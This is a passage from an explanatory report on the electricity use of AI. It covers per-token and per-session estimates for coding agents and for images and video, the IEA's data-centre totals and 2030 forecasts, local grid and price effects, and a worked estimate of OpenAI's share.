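The price of a cached token is weak evidence of its energy use, because companies also set prices for commercial reasons. Chkir, Danish and colleagues measured a related effect directly in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026), recording the energy needed to write a token while the model read different amounts of stored text. When the stored text grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens, the energy per token rose by 17% to 18% in two models with an older design, and by 3% to 4% in two models with designs that store or read less.

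The results suggest that the energy used for cached text depends on how much the model writes in each call, which a fixed rate per cached token doesn't account for. They can't show which of Hausfather's three assumptions is closest, because the models tested had at most about 7 billion parameters and his calls averaged about 220,000 cached tokens, more than a hundred times the longest text in the test.

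The rates for new tokens are uncertain too. Bistline and colleagues scaled them from Google's 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt, assuming that this prompt involves about 500 tokens and that writing a token takes three times as much energy as reading one. The rates are too high if the median prompt involves more than 500 tokens, and too low if Claude's models are larger than those that handle typical Gemini prompts.

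Counting only the output would give a much lower estimate. Oviedo and colleagues suggest approximating an agent's energy use from its total output, excluding tool use and the extra work of handling long conversations. At their 0.31 Wh per 300 tokens, Hausfather's 13 million output tokens would use about 13 kWh, less than a tenth of his estimate. The new input tokens would add considerably to this total, even if re-reading used no energy.

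### Other estimates for agents

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026), who works in software, made a similar calculation from a month of Claude Code logs. Couch started with Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a query with a 100,000-token input, and assumed that an output token uses five times as much energy as an input token because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. This gives 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Couch deliberately chose the longest input to get a high estimate. Epoch AI's figure for a 10,000-token input would have given rates about half as high.

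The median session in Couch's logs had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 Wh. Couch often ran two or three agents at once, and the total for a median workday was 1,300 Wh. Hausfather's median session had more than a hundred calls and about ten million tokens, and used about 600 Wh. The sessions differ mainly in size, since Couch's median session used about 69 Wh per million tokens and Hausfather's use averaged 53 Wh per million.

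Josh You of Epoch AI suggested checking Couch's estimate against Anthropic's total power use. Couch's estimate works out at about 75 Wh per dollar spent. With Anthropic's yearly revenue at around $10 billion at the time, that implies an average of 85 megawatts for answering queries. Josh You put the real figure at more than 80 megawatts. This suggests that Couch's rates are not far too high, but they could be too low.

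In *A plug for a tool I made*, Andy Masley, a writer on AI and the environment, offers a calculator of the emissions and water use that chatbots add. According to Hausfather, the calculator gave about 459 Wh in June 2026 for an agent session of 100,000 tokens with Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. Per token, that is more than 80 times Hausfather's average.

The calculator and Hausfather probably count tokens differently. If the calculator counts the length of the conversation, it counts each token once, while Hausfather counts a token every time the model re-reads it. In the 50-call example above, the conversation is about 120,000 tokens long, but the model processes 3.45 million tokens, which would take about 180 Wh at Hausfather's average rate. The remaining difference is well within the uncertainty of these estimates.

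Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured an average of 348 Wh for one agent job, according to Earth911's *Understanding the Environmental and Community Impact of AI and Data Centers*. That was 136 times as much as the same model used for a simple question. The chips were idle for more than half of the test while web searches and other programs ran. Chips draw less power when idle, so Earth911's conclusion that more than half of the energy went to idle hardware does not follow. A commercial service could also use the idle time to answer other people's queries. The simple question used about 2.6 Wh, roughly ten times the commercial figures, so the result for the agent job is probably high as well.

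Bistline and colleagues compare a wider set of tasks. They write that energy use per task varies by a factor of more than 100. Hausfather, reading their chart, puts the factor at more than 100,000, from thousandths of a watt-hour for sorting text into categories to between 50 and 500 Wh for an agent task with 5 to 50 model calls.

Bistline and colleagues estimated the figures for agents in that chart rather than measuring them. They multiplied the energy of an ordinary chatbot prompt by ratios from AI Energy Score, which found that reasoning models use about 30 times as much energy as standard models on average, and up to 113 times as much. Hausfather's median session is close to the top of their range, but this only weakly supports their estimates, because both sets of figures depend on Google's 0.24 Wh.

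### Images and video

Image models usually start from random noise and refine the whole picture in a set number of steps, so the energy they use depends mainly on the model, the size of the picture and the number of steps, and hardly at all on the length of the prompt. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* and the ML.ENERGY researchers tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open image model. A standard image took about 0.6 Wh, including an allowance for the rest of the data centre. Doubling the number of steps raised this to about 1.2 Wh, or four times the energy of an ordinary text answer.

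Video takes far more energy because the model has to produce many frames that fit together. In the same tests, a five-second clip from the open model CogVideoX took about 940 Wh. At that rate, an hour of video would take about 680 kWh, four times as much as Hausfather's eight weeks of coding. An earlier version of the model, which produced fewer frames at a lower resolution, used about 30 Wh per clip.

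Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current commercial services. Newer services may use less energy because of better chips and software, or more because they make longer and sharper clips. The range fits the IEA's warning that energy use can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

| Task | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer, typically 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues |
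| One image | 0.6 to 1.2 Wh | *MIT Technology Review* |
| Reasoning answer, typically 5,000 tokens | 3.9 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Median coding session | 41 Wh | Couch |
| Mean prompt to a coding agent | 150 Wh | Hausfather |
| Agent job in a laboratory | 348 Wh | KAIST, reported by Earth911 |
| Median coding session with larger jobs | 600 Wh | Hausfather |
| Five-second video | 940 Wh | *MIT Technology Review* |

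### How typical is one heavy user?

Hausfather, who averaged 57 million tokens a day, writes that he uses AI tools more than most people and that software engineers, researchers and data analysts like him are probably far above the average. *AI and Energy* reports that its author, another Claude Code user, used nearly two billion tokens and about 100 kWh in a month, a similar rate. Couch's median day corresponds to roughly 19 million tokens.

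*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes only about 10 million tokens for an agent doing the equivalent of an eight-hour workday. The author first assumed 140 million but lowered the number after seeing data on real agent use. None of these sources uses a representative sample, and people who publish their own logs probably use agents more heavily than most.

Even one person's use varies greatly. Hausfather used about 3 kWh on an average day but 11 kWh on the heaviest, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. Bai and colleagues ran each of their software problems four times with every model. The run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and the largest differences were 30-fold. Experts' estimates of a task's difficulty are also a poor guide to its token use. Of the problems that experts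 expected a programmer to solve within 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The pattern in Hausfather's logs probably applies to other coding agents, since Bai and colleagues also found that input accounts for most of the tokens. His figure of 150 Wh per prompt applies much less widely, because it depends on how much work he gives the agent in each prompt. Someone who asks for a small correction may use a tiny fraction of that energy.

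### Prompts, completed tasks or tokens

Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips, which leaves out the distance. A prompt can be a request for a joke or for a day's programming, so the average energy per prompt is a poor estimate for either. The same problem affects any comparison of prompt counts between people who use chatbots and people who use agents.

Energy per completed task is closer to what users want to know. It is the energy used by all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose one agent uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds four times out of five, while another uses 60 Wh and succeeds twice out of five. The first uses 125 Wh per completed task and the second 150 Wh, although the second uses less per attempt.

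Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, the difference was about two million tokens per problem. Using more tokens on the same problem did not reliably help, and in high-token runs the models often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

Most tasks, unlike software problems, don't come with tests that show whether a solution works. Bistline and colleagues consider emissions per completed task a possible future unit, but note that there is no auditable way to measure the quality of the results. They recommend tokens instead, because companies already log them for billing and energy use roughly tracks their number.

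Without token counts, a company has to estimate its emissions from its spending, and the estimate can be far off. For a hypothetical company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, Bistline and colleagues estimate 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from spending and 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes from detailed token counts. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Bistline adds that a benchmark without batching would give 54 tonnes.

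Estimating energy from a total token count can also mislead, because it treats cached tokens like any others. If Google's median prompt has 500 tokens, it uses 480 Wh per million tokens, about nine times Hausfather's average. Applying that rate to his 3.2 billion tokens would give more than 1,500 kWh instead of 170 kWh. Bistline and colleagues would accept a separate rate for cached tokens if a provider published one. However, their list of figures that providers should disclose includes only the energy of input and output tokens, with no separate entry for cached tokens, which made up 96% of Hausfather's use.

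## How much electricity do data centres use in total?

Analysts calculate the total electricity use of data centres from the computers that companies install, so it covers everything those computers do. Unlike the estimates for agents, this calculation does not require a figure for the energy used per token.

### How analysts build the totals

Nobody meters all the world's data centres together, so the IEA models their consumption. Its key input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Adding up several years of shipments and subtracting the machines that companies have retired gives the number in use. In simplified form, the rest of the calculation is:

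Annual energy = servers × maximum power × utilisation × PUE × 8,760 hours

Utilisation is a server's average power as a share of its maximum. Suppose companies run a million AI chips in eight-chip servers that draw at most 10.2 kW each. Together, the 125,000 servers could draw up to 1.28 GW. At 70% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the data centres would draw 1.07 GW on average, or 9.4 TWh over a year. At 50% utilisation, the annual total would be 6.7 TWh. Sales figures show how many servers exist, but not their utilisation or whether some are still in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection.

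Company reports and utility meter readings can be used to partly check estimates of the total. Large technology companies publish their yearly electricity use but, as Ritchie points out, not how much goes to each kind of work. Utilities meter the electricity they deliver to large customers, which helps most where data centres are a big part of demand.

Satellite images show which sites companies are building. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency uses such images to track 93 large AI-only data centres and found a tenfold increase in capacity in two years. Capacity is the most power a site can draw, so this figure does not measure the energy used.

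The IEA acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" even about current consumption. Another estimate, reported in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), puts the 2025 total at 447 TWh, 8% below the IEA's 485 TWh. The article also reports a forecast that consumption will rise by 26% in 2026, to 565 TWh. If the IEA's total grows by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will be almost the same.

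The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its reviewers, along with Jonathan Koomey and Sasha Luccioni, who are known for their work on the energy use of computing. The companies have the best data on their own servers, but they have an interest in how the results look.

### Growth in 2025 and the forecast for 2030

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, to 155 TWh. They therefore added about 52 TWh, nearly three-quarters of the 70 TWh increase for all data centres. Electricity use by all other data centres grew by about 6%.

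In its April 2026 report, the IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's figures for world consumption as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. On those figures, data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to 2.8%, and they would account for about 9% of the growth in world demand, less than is often assumed. Ritchie's figure of 1.5% for 2025 implies a larger world total, perhaps because it is a share of electricity generated rather than consumed.

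The IEA expects the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, to roughly 465 TWh, or about half of the total for all data centres. This forecast depends on growth slowing to an average of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If consumption continued to grow by 50% a year until 2030, AI-focused data centres alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh.

The IEA expects one mainly because equipment is in short supply. Manufacturers cannot make enough gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Many projects also have to wait for permits and grid connections.

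The IEA also models one case with faster growth and two with slower growth. Ritchie reports that all three are within about 100 TWh of the main projection in 2030, because data centres take years to build and the same bottlenecks affect every case. The range is much wider after 2030. In the IEA's 2025 scenarios, projected consumption in 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh if AI adoption was slower than expected to more than 1,700 TWh if it was faster.

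According to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026), the November 2026 outlook puts data-centre electricity use at about 1,000 TWh in 2030. That is slightly above the April figure, but rounding may explain the difference. In this forecast, data-centre emissions rise by 70% while electricity use doubles, so emissions per kWh would fall by about 15%. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and renewables around 70% in the European Union.

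### How much is AI, and how much is in the United States?

AI-focused data centres used about 32% of all data-centre electricity in 2025. AI's own share could differ, because that figure groups electricity use by building rather than by task. Estimates made before the 2025 data came out were lower. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025), a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, writes that about a quarter of data centres' electricity supports AI, but also cites an estimate of 11% for 2025.

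The IEA's 2025 report also breaks down by equipment the growth in electricity use that it projects between 2024 and 2030. Accelerated servers, which contain AI chips, account for almost half of the increase, and conventional servers for around 20%. Cooling, storage, networks and other equipment account for most of the rest.

The United States has by far the largest share. The IEA gives the expected growth in each region in both terawatt-hours and per cent, from which the 2024 level can be worked out:

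| Region | 2024 | Growth to 2030 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 185 TWh | 240 TWh | 425 TWh |
| China | 105 TWh | 175 TWh | 280 TWh |
| Europe | 65 TWh | 45 TWh | 110 TWh |
| Japan | 20 TWh | 15 TWh | 35 TWh |
| World | 415 TWh | 530 TWh | 945 TWh |

The United States used about 45% of the world total in 2024 and is projected to use about the same share in 2030. Its data centres used around 540 kWh per person in 2024, compared with less than 1 kWh in Africa. These figures count electricity in the country where the data centre is located, so part of the US total serves people in other countries.

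Data centres use about 5% of US electricity, and AI-focused ones use around 2%, according to Ritchie. Data centres could account for as much as half of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years, partly because other uses are growing slowly. Lovins considers it plausible that they will account for about a quarter of the growth over the rest of the decade.

### Why announced gigawatts are not energy used

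A gigawatt drawn constantly for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, but multiplying the gigawatts announced for planned projects by 8.76 gives far too high a figure for future consumption. Suppose a utility has requests for 10 GW from data-centre developers:

| Stage | Assumption | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | All projects go ahead | 10 GW |
| Built by 2030 | Developers cancel or delay half | 5 GW |
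| Filled with servers | Servers need 60% of the grid connection | 3 GW |
| Average draw | Servers run at 75% of their maximum | 2.25 GW |

The data centres would use about 20 TWh in 2030, while multiplying the requests by 8.76 would give 88 TWh. The percentages are invented, but each step also happens with real projects. The IEA expects that some planned projects will not go ahead. It also says that operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers gradually. Satellite images show that only around one-fifth of US projects designed to generate their own power from gas have started clearing land or building.

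Requests for new power have exceeded peak demand in both the United Kingdom and Texas. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. If they drew that much constantly, they would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. According to Lovins, the Texas grid operator had received requests for 99 GW of new demand by February 2025, up from 41 GW a year earlier. The highest demand ever recorded there was 85.5 GW. Less than half of the requested power was for data centres, and the rest was for cryptocurrency miners, hydrogen producers and other industry.

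### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI also measures AI in gigawatts, but its estimate of current demand covers AI computing already in use. In its guide, Ostrovsky estimates that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. This fits the IEA's figures reasonably well. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW, and another year of 50% growth would raise that average to 27 GW.

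Individual data centres are also growing. The first phase of a new Meta data centre, due to open by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, about equal to Seattle's peak demand. Running at full power all year, it would use 15 TWh, or 3% of what all data centres used in 2025. If present trends continue, training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest US power plant can generate only about 7 GW, so companies might have to spread the training over several connected data centres.

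Epoch AI and the IEA differ much more about the future. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues at its recent pace. If they drew 80% of that power on average, they would use 700 TWh a year. The IEA projects that all US data centres, including those not used for AI, will use about 425 TWh in 2030. It assumes that shortages of equipment and grid connections will hold back the growth in demand.

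### The dispute over forecasts

Past forecasts of computers' electricity use give reason for caution. In 1999, the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins recalls that many people, including senior officials, believed this, and that investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that turned out to be unnecessary. In 2023, data centres used 4.4% of US electricity. Information technology also includes computers in homes and offices, but those cannot explain the gap between 4.4% and half.

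Lovins argues that the same mistake may be happening again. Forecasts of consumption depend on assumptions about how many people will use AI, what they will use it for, and how quickly it will become more efficient, and errors in these assumptions multiply. If demand for AI services is half of what a forecaster expects and each service takes half the expected energy, consumption will be a quarter of the forecast. Lovins warns that utilities could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants and lines for data centres that never open or cannot pay their bills.

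Some organisations with a financial stake in the outcome share this concern. The three main US credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that demand could be much lower than announced. In Georgia, where data centres account for 80% of the expected growth in the main utility's sales, five technology companies challenged the forecast, even though it depended on demand from companies like them.

Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's earlier projection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that US electricity consumption will grow by close to 2% in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. These figures weaken the claim in Lovins's May 2025 essay that growth in US electricity demand due to AI was barely distinguishable from ordinary variation. The essay's warning about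 overbuilding is harder to dismiss, because a utility that plans for every request it receives can build too much even when demand is growing fast.

Other forecasts are much higher than the IEA's. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) cites forecasts for 2030 of 1,500 TWh from the International Monetary Fund and more than 2,000 TWh from the consulting firm McKinsey. Consumption was 485 TWh in 2025. To reach 2,000 TWh in 2030, it would have to grow by 33% a year, nearly twice the 2025 rate. Growth that fast is unlikely before 2030 if the shortages the IEA describes continue.

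### Counting more than electricity

Kolasi and Damiani also argue that electricity is the wrong thing to count. They estimate that AI accounts for up to 1.1% of the world's energy demand in 2026, which would be more energy than the United Kingdom uses, and roughly 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Ritchie puts AI at less than 0.2% of final energy in 2025.

One reason for the gap is that Kolasi and Damiani include the energy needed to make chips, steel, cement and cables, to transport equipment and to construct buildings. They compare this to the water footprint of beef, most of which comes from growing the animals' feed. Leaving out manufacturing understates AI's effect, especially since factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced chips with electricity generated mainly from coal and gas.

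The other reason is their definition of AI, which includes any system that relies on neural networks or symbolic logic, such as industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and decision software in hospitals. Ritchie's estimate is based on AI-focused data centres, so the two results would differ even if both calculations were perfect.

A life-cycle share also cannot be compared directly with the usual shares for other industries. Kolasi and Damiani count the energy used to make a data centre's steel towards AI, but ordinary energy statistics count it towards the steel industry. If every industry's share included its suppliers, the shares would add up to more than 100%. Kolasi and Damiani describe their result as a first approximation with "various flaws, omissions, and simplifying assumptions", and they hope it will support political action for more public control over AI's expansion. Their estimate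 is better evidence that manufacturing matters than of AI's exact share.

### Why a small world share can be a large local one

A data centre can serve users on other continents, so companies can build many of them in the same few places. Ritchie compares this to supplying all the world's kettles or washing machines from a handful of local grids. Data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland. In Virginia they used about a quarter in 2023, and some later, less certain estimates are as high as 40%. Lovins reports that the utility serving northern Virginia's main cluster has contracts for another 40 GW, about eight times the area's existing data-centre load.

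New data centres can raise or lower electricity prices, though higher bills are a common objection to them. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 billion kWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kWh to cover that cost. If new data centres use another 2 billion kWh and the grid has enough spare capacity, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new lines and power stations, and divides that cost among all its customers, they pay 11.7 cents.

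The evidence from the United States on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. In states with many data centres, such as Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Developers may choose states where electricity is cheap and plentiful, so this does not show that data centres lowered prices.

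In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to the construction of data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. In Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, data-centre demand also grew, but prices rose only about as much as the national average. If these observers are right, customers can pay for data centres that never open, because the forecasts raise prices before anyone knows which projects will go ahead.

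Household bills also depend on how regulators divide the costs. Colorado's largest utility offers data centres a ten-year discount of 3 cents per kWh, and Lovins writes that other customers make up the lost revenue. An independent state study in Virginia found that household bills could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. To protect households, Lovins proposes that developers guarantee payment for the power they request and back the guarantee with bonds or insurance.

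Air pollution depends on where and how companies generate the electricity. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre, reportedly without pollution controls. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. According to Ostrovsky, an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* magazine found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in surrounding neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The timing suggests that the turbines caused the increase, but the analysis did not measure illness.

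Many data centres are far from homes or take all their power from the grid, so they do not have this effect on their neighbours. But waiting times for grid connections give developers a reason to install their own turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas generation at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To supply power reliably, these sites need generating capacity 30% to 70% above their demand.

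## Why does multiplying queries not give the total?

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, according to a news report that Oviedo and colleagues cite. At 0.34 Wh each, Sam Altman's figure for an average query, these queries would use 0.85 GWh a day, or 0.31 TWh a year. That is less than 0.1% of the 485 TWh the world's data centres used in 2025.

Dividing the total by the number of queries doesn't give the energy use of one query either. For ChatGPT, 485 TWh divided by a year of queries is about 530 Wh per query, roughly 1,600 times Altman's figure, because the total includes a lot of work besides ChatGPT.

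Queries to other chatbots cannot account for the difference. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Search engines handle roughly 10 billion searches a day, so 4 TWh is about 1.1 Wh per query, three times Altman's figure. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation gives 2.7 TWh a year for 10 billion AI queries a day, or 1.2 TWh if efficiency improves further.

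### Microsoft's simulation of a billion queries

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a service that answers a billion ordinary text queries a day. The median query uses 0.31 Wh. Multiplying that by a billion gives 0.31 GWh, but the simulated daily total is 0.73 GWh, more than twice as much.

Some of the difference comes from a factor of 1.31, applied to the whole service to cover equipment that the per-query figure leaves out. Dividing 0.73 GWh by 1.31 gives 0.56 GWh, so the mean is about 0.56 Wh per query, 1.8 times the median.

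The mean is higher mainly because the simulation draws answer lengths from an exponential distribution, in which most answers are short and a few are very long. Its mean is 1.44 times its median (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 433. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from combining three models, since the least efficient uses nearly five times as much energy as the most efficient for an answer of the same length.

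The factor of 1.31 has three parts:

- **Changing demand:** The simulated load rises and falls between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day. A server that draws 11.3 kW when busy and 2.7 kW when idle then does 75% of its maximum work with 81% of its maximum energy. This adds 8% to the energy per query.
- **Networks:** Switches and cables inside the data centre add 10%. Oviedo and colleagues rounded this up from about 8% in one of Nvidia's reference designs.
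- **Spare servers:** Machines that wait for breakdowns and surges add another 10%, close to the share that Google measured for its idle machines.

Multiplying 1.08 by 1.10 and 1.10 gives 1.31. Google's 0.24 Wh figure already includes idle machines, so multiplying it by 1.31 would count them twice.

In a second version of the simulation, 10% of the queries are long ones, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, and the total rises to 1.7 GWh. The 100 million long queries use about 1.04 GWh of this, or about 60%, and the 900 million ordinary ones use about 0.66 GWh. Without the overhead factor, a long query uses about 8 Wh on average, about twice the median of 3.9 Wh.

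The 10% share is an assumption. Oviedo and colleagues chose it so that long queries would produce about half of all tokens, as in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. But at the simulation's median lengths, long queries would produce nearly two-thirds of the tokens. Developers may also need long answers more often than people who chat with ChatGPT, so 1.7 GWh could be too high for an ordinary chatbot.

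Multiplying 2.5 billion queries a day by Altman's 0.34 Wh gives 0.31 TWh a year. If ChatGPT's queries were like those in the simulation, they would use 0.67 TWh a year. If a tenth of them were long, they would use 1.55 TWh, five times the result of simple multiplication. But if Altman's figure is a true mean that covers long answers and all the equipment, 0.31 TWh is correct for the queries in the count. OpenAI has not explained whether the 0.34 Wh is such a mean.

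Agents could add much more to the total. Zeke Hausfather's prompts to a coding agent used an estimated 150 Wh each on average. At that rate, 5.7 million agent prompts would use as much energy as 2.5 billion ordinary queries. About 280,000 people with his habits would send that many prompts in a day. AI companies don't publish how many such users they have.

### Use through other software

Businesses often use AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model. A shop's customer-service program might send thousands of requests an hour without anyone opening ChatGPT or Gemini. Pichai (2026) reports in *I/O 2026* that Google's APIs were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute. That is roughly 820 trillion a month, about a quarter of the 3.2 quadrillion that Google reports for all its products. Over the previous year,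 more than 375 business customers had each used over a trillion tokens.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's published computing capacity probably excludes this service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including it would add about 25% to OpenAI's computing power, and at most 50%.

Some AI features run without a request from the user. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Largely because of these summaries, Google is probably the world's biggest producer of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But the summaries' energy use is likely to be modest. If a summary uses no more energy than a simple text query, the total for all web searches would be below 4 TWh a year, according to the IEA's calculation.

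Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see online, may use more. They run whenever someone opens a feed, and many now use the same kind of AI model as chatbots. Epoch AI cites estimates that these systems took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, and its own estimate is that Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power. If electricity use is proportional to computing power, Meta's recommender systems would account for about 5% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres, or nearly 8 TWh. That is 25 times the figure for ChatGPT queries. The estimate is very rough, partly because some of these systems may run in ordinary data centres.

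### Training and experiments

OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference had a smaller share in 2024, when OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion (31%) on inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

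Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Epoch AI calculates the company's inference spending from its revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%. If the other 60% of revenue paid for running the models, inference cost $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the company's combined spending on training and inference.

Counting only a model's final training run would leave out most of this work. At OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and training, according to Ostrovsky.

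These figures are shares of spending or computing power, and shares of electricity may differ. Epoch AI explains that experiments use chips less fully because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A company pays the same rent for an idle chip as for a busy one, but the idle chip draws less power. Research and training therefore probably account for a smaller share of electricity than of spending.

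The balance between training and inference seems to be different for AI as a whole. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, quotes the IEA as finding that AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference". This is consistent with the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the world's largest models, because many other companies only run models that someone else has trained. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

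### A worked account for 2025

OpenAI has published enough about its computing capacity for a rough estimate of its electricity use. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025, which Epoch AI treats as year-end figures. Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer. The calculation has four steps:

1. If capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 1.1 GW.
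2. If the computers drew three-quarters of that power on average, they used about 7.4 TWh over the year.
3. If electricity use followed computing power, research and training used half of this, or 3.7 TWh, and inference used the other 3.7 TWh.
4. ChatGPT queries at 0.34 Wh each used 0.31 TWh, or about 8% of the electricity for inference and 4% of the company's total.

The three-quarters share is an assumption, and Friar does not state whether the capacity includes cooling. Even if the computers drew only half the stated power, inference would have used about 2.5 TWh, eight times the figure for ChatGPT queries.

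The remaining 3.4 TWh of inference has to cover images, video, coding agents, business customers, spare capacity and any long answers that Altman's average leaves out. Microsoft's simulation with 10% long queries would account for about 1.2 TWh of it. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the rest.

The same numbers give an approximate account of the world total:

| Part of the world total in 2025 | Electricity |
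|---|---|
| Data centres not focused on AI | 330 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres, excluding OpenAI's share | 148 TWh |
| OpenAI's research and training | 3.7 TWh |
| OpenAI's other inference | 3.4 TWh |
| ChatGPT queries at 0.34 Wh | 0.3 TWh |
| Total | 485 TWh |

The table is based on the assumption that all of OpenAI's computers are in AI-focused data centres. Its estimate for OpenAI could also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the same share of 155 TWh would be 16 to 23 TWh. That is probably too high for the whole year, because OpenAI began 2025 with a third of the capacity it had at the end and a smaller share of the world total. With either estimate, ChatGPT queries are a small part of OpenAI's electricity use, and OpenAI is a small part of the world total.

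The 330 TWh used by data centres that are not focused on AI is by far the largest item, but the boundary between AI and other work is uncertain. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet cite an IEA estimate that AI work on specialised servers took about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, or roughly 62 TWh. The IEA's growth figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 103 TWh that year. The second figure may be higher because it also includes the buildings' ordinary servers, storage and cooling.

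### Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. The techniques include training small models to imitate larger ones and using only part of a model for each token.

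The final figure was 0.24 Wh, so the median prompt must have used about 8 Wh a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was only 0.3 Wh. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect an unusually inefficient starting point. Because of how Google calculates its median, moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model could also lower the figure sharply, even if the larger models used as much energy as before. Google notes that the figure may change as it adds models and people use them differently.

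Google's total electricity use rose 37% in 2025, the largest increase in the company's history (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). It had risen 27% the year before, and the 2025 total was about 3.5 times the 2019 level (Axios, 2026, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*). Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), about 12 TWh more than in 2024.

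### How much of the growth is a rebound?

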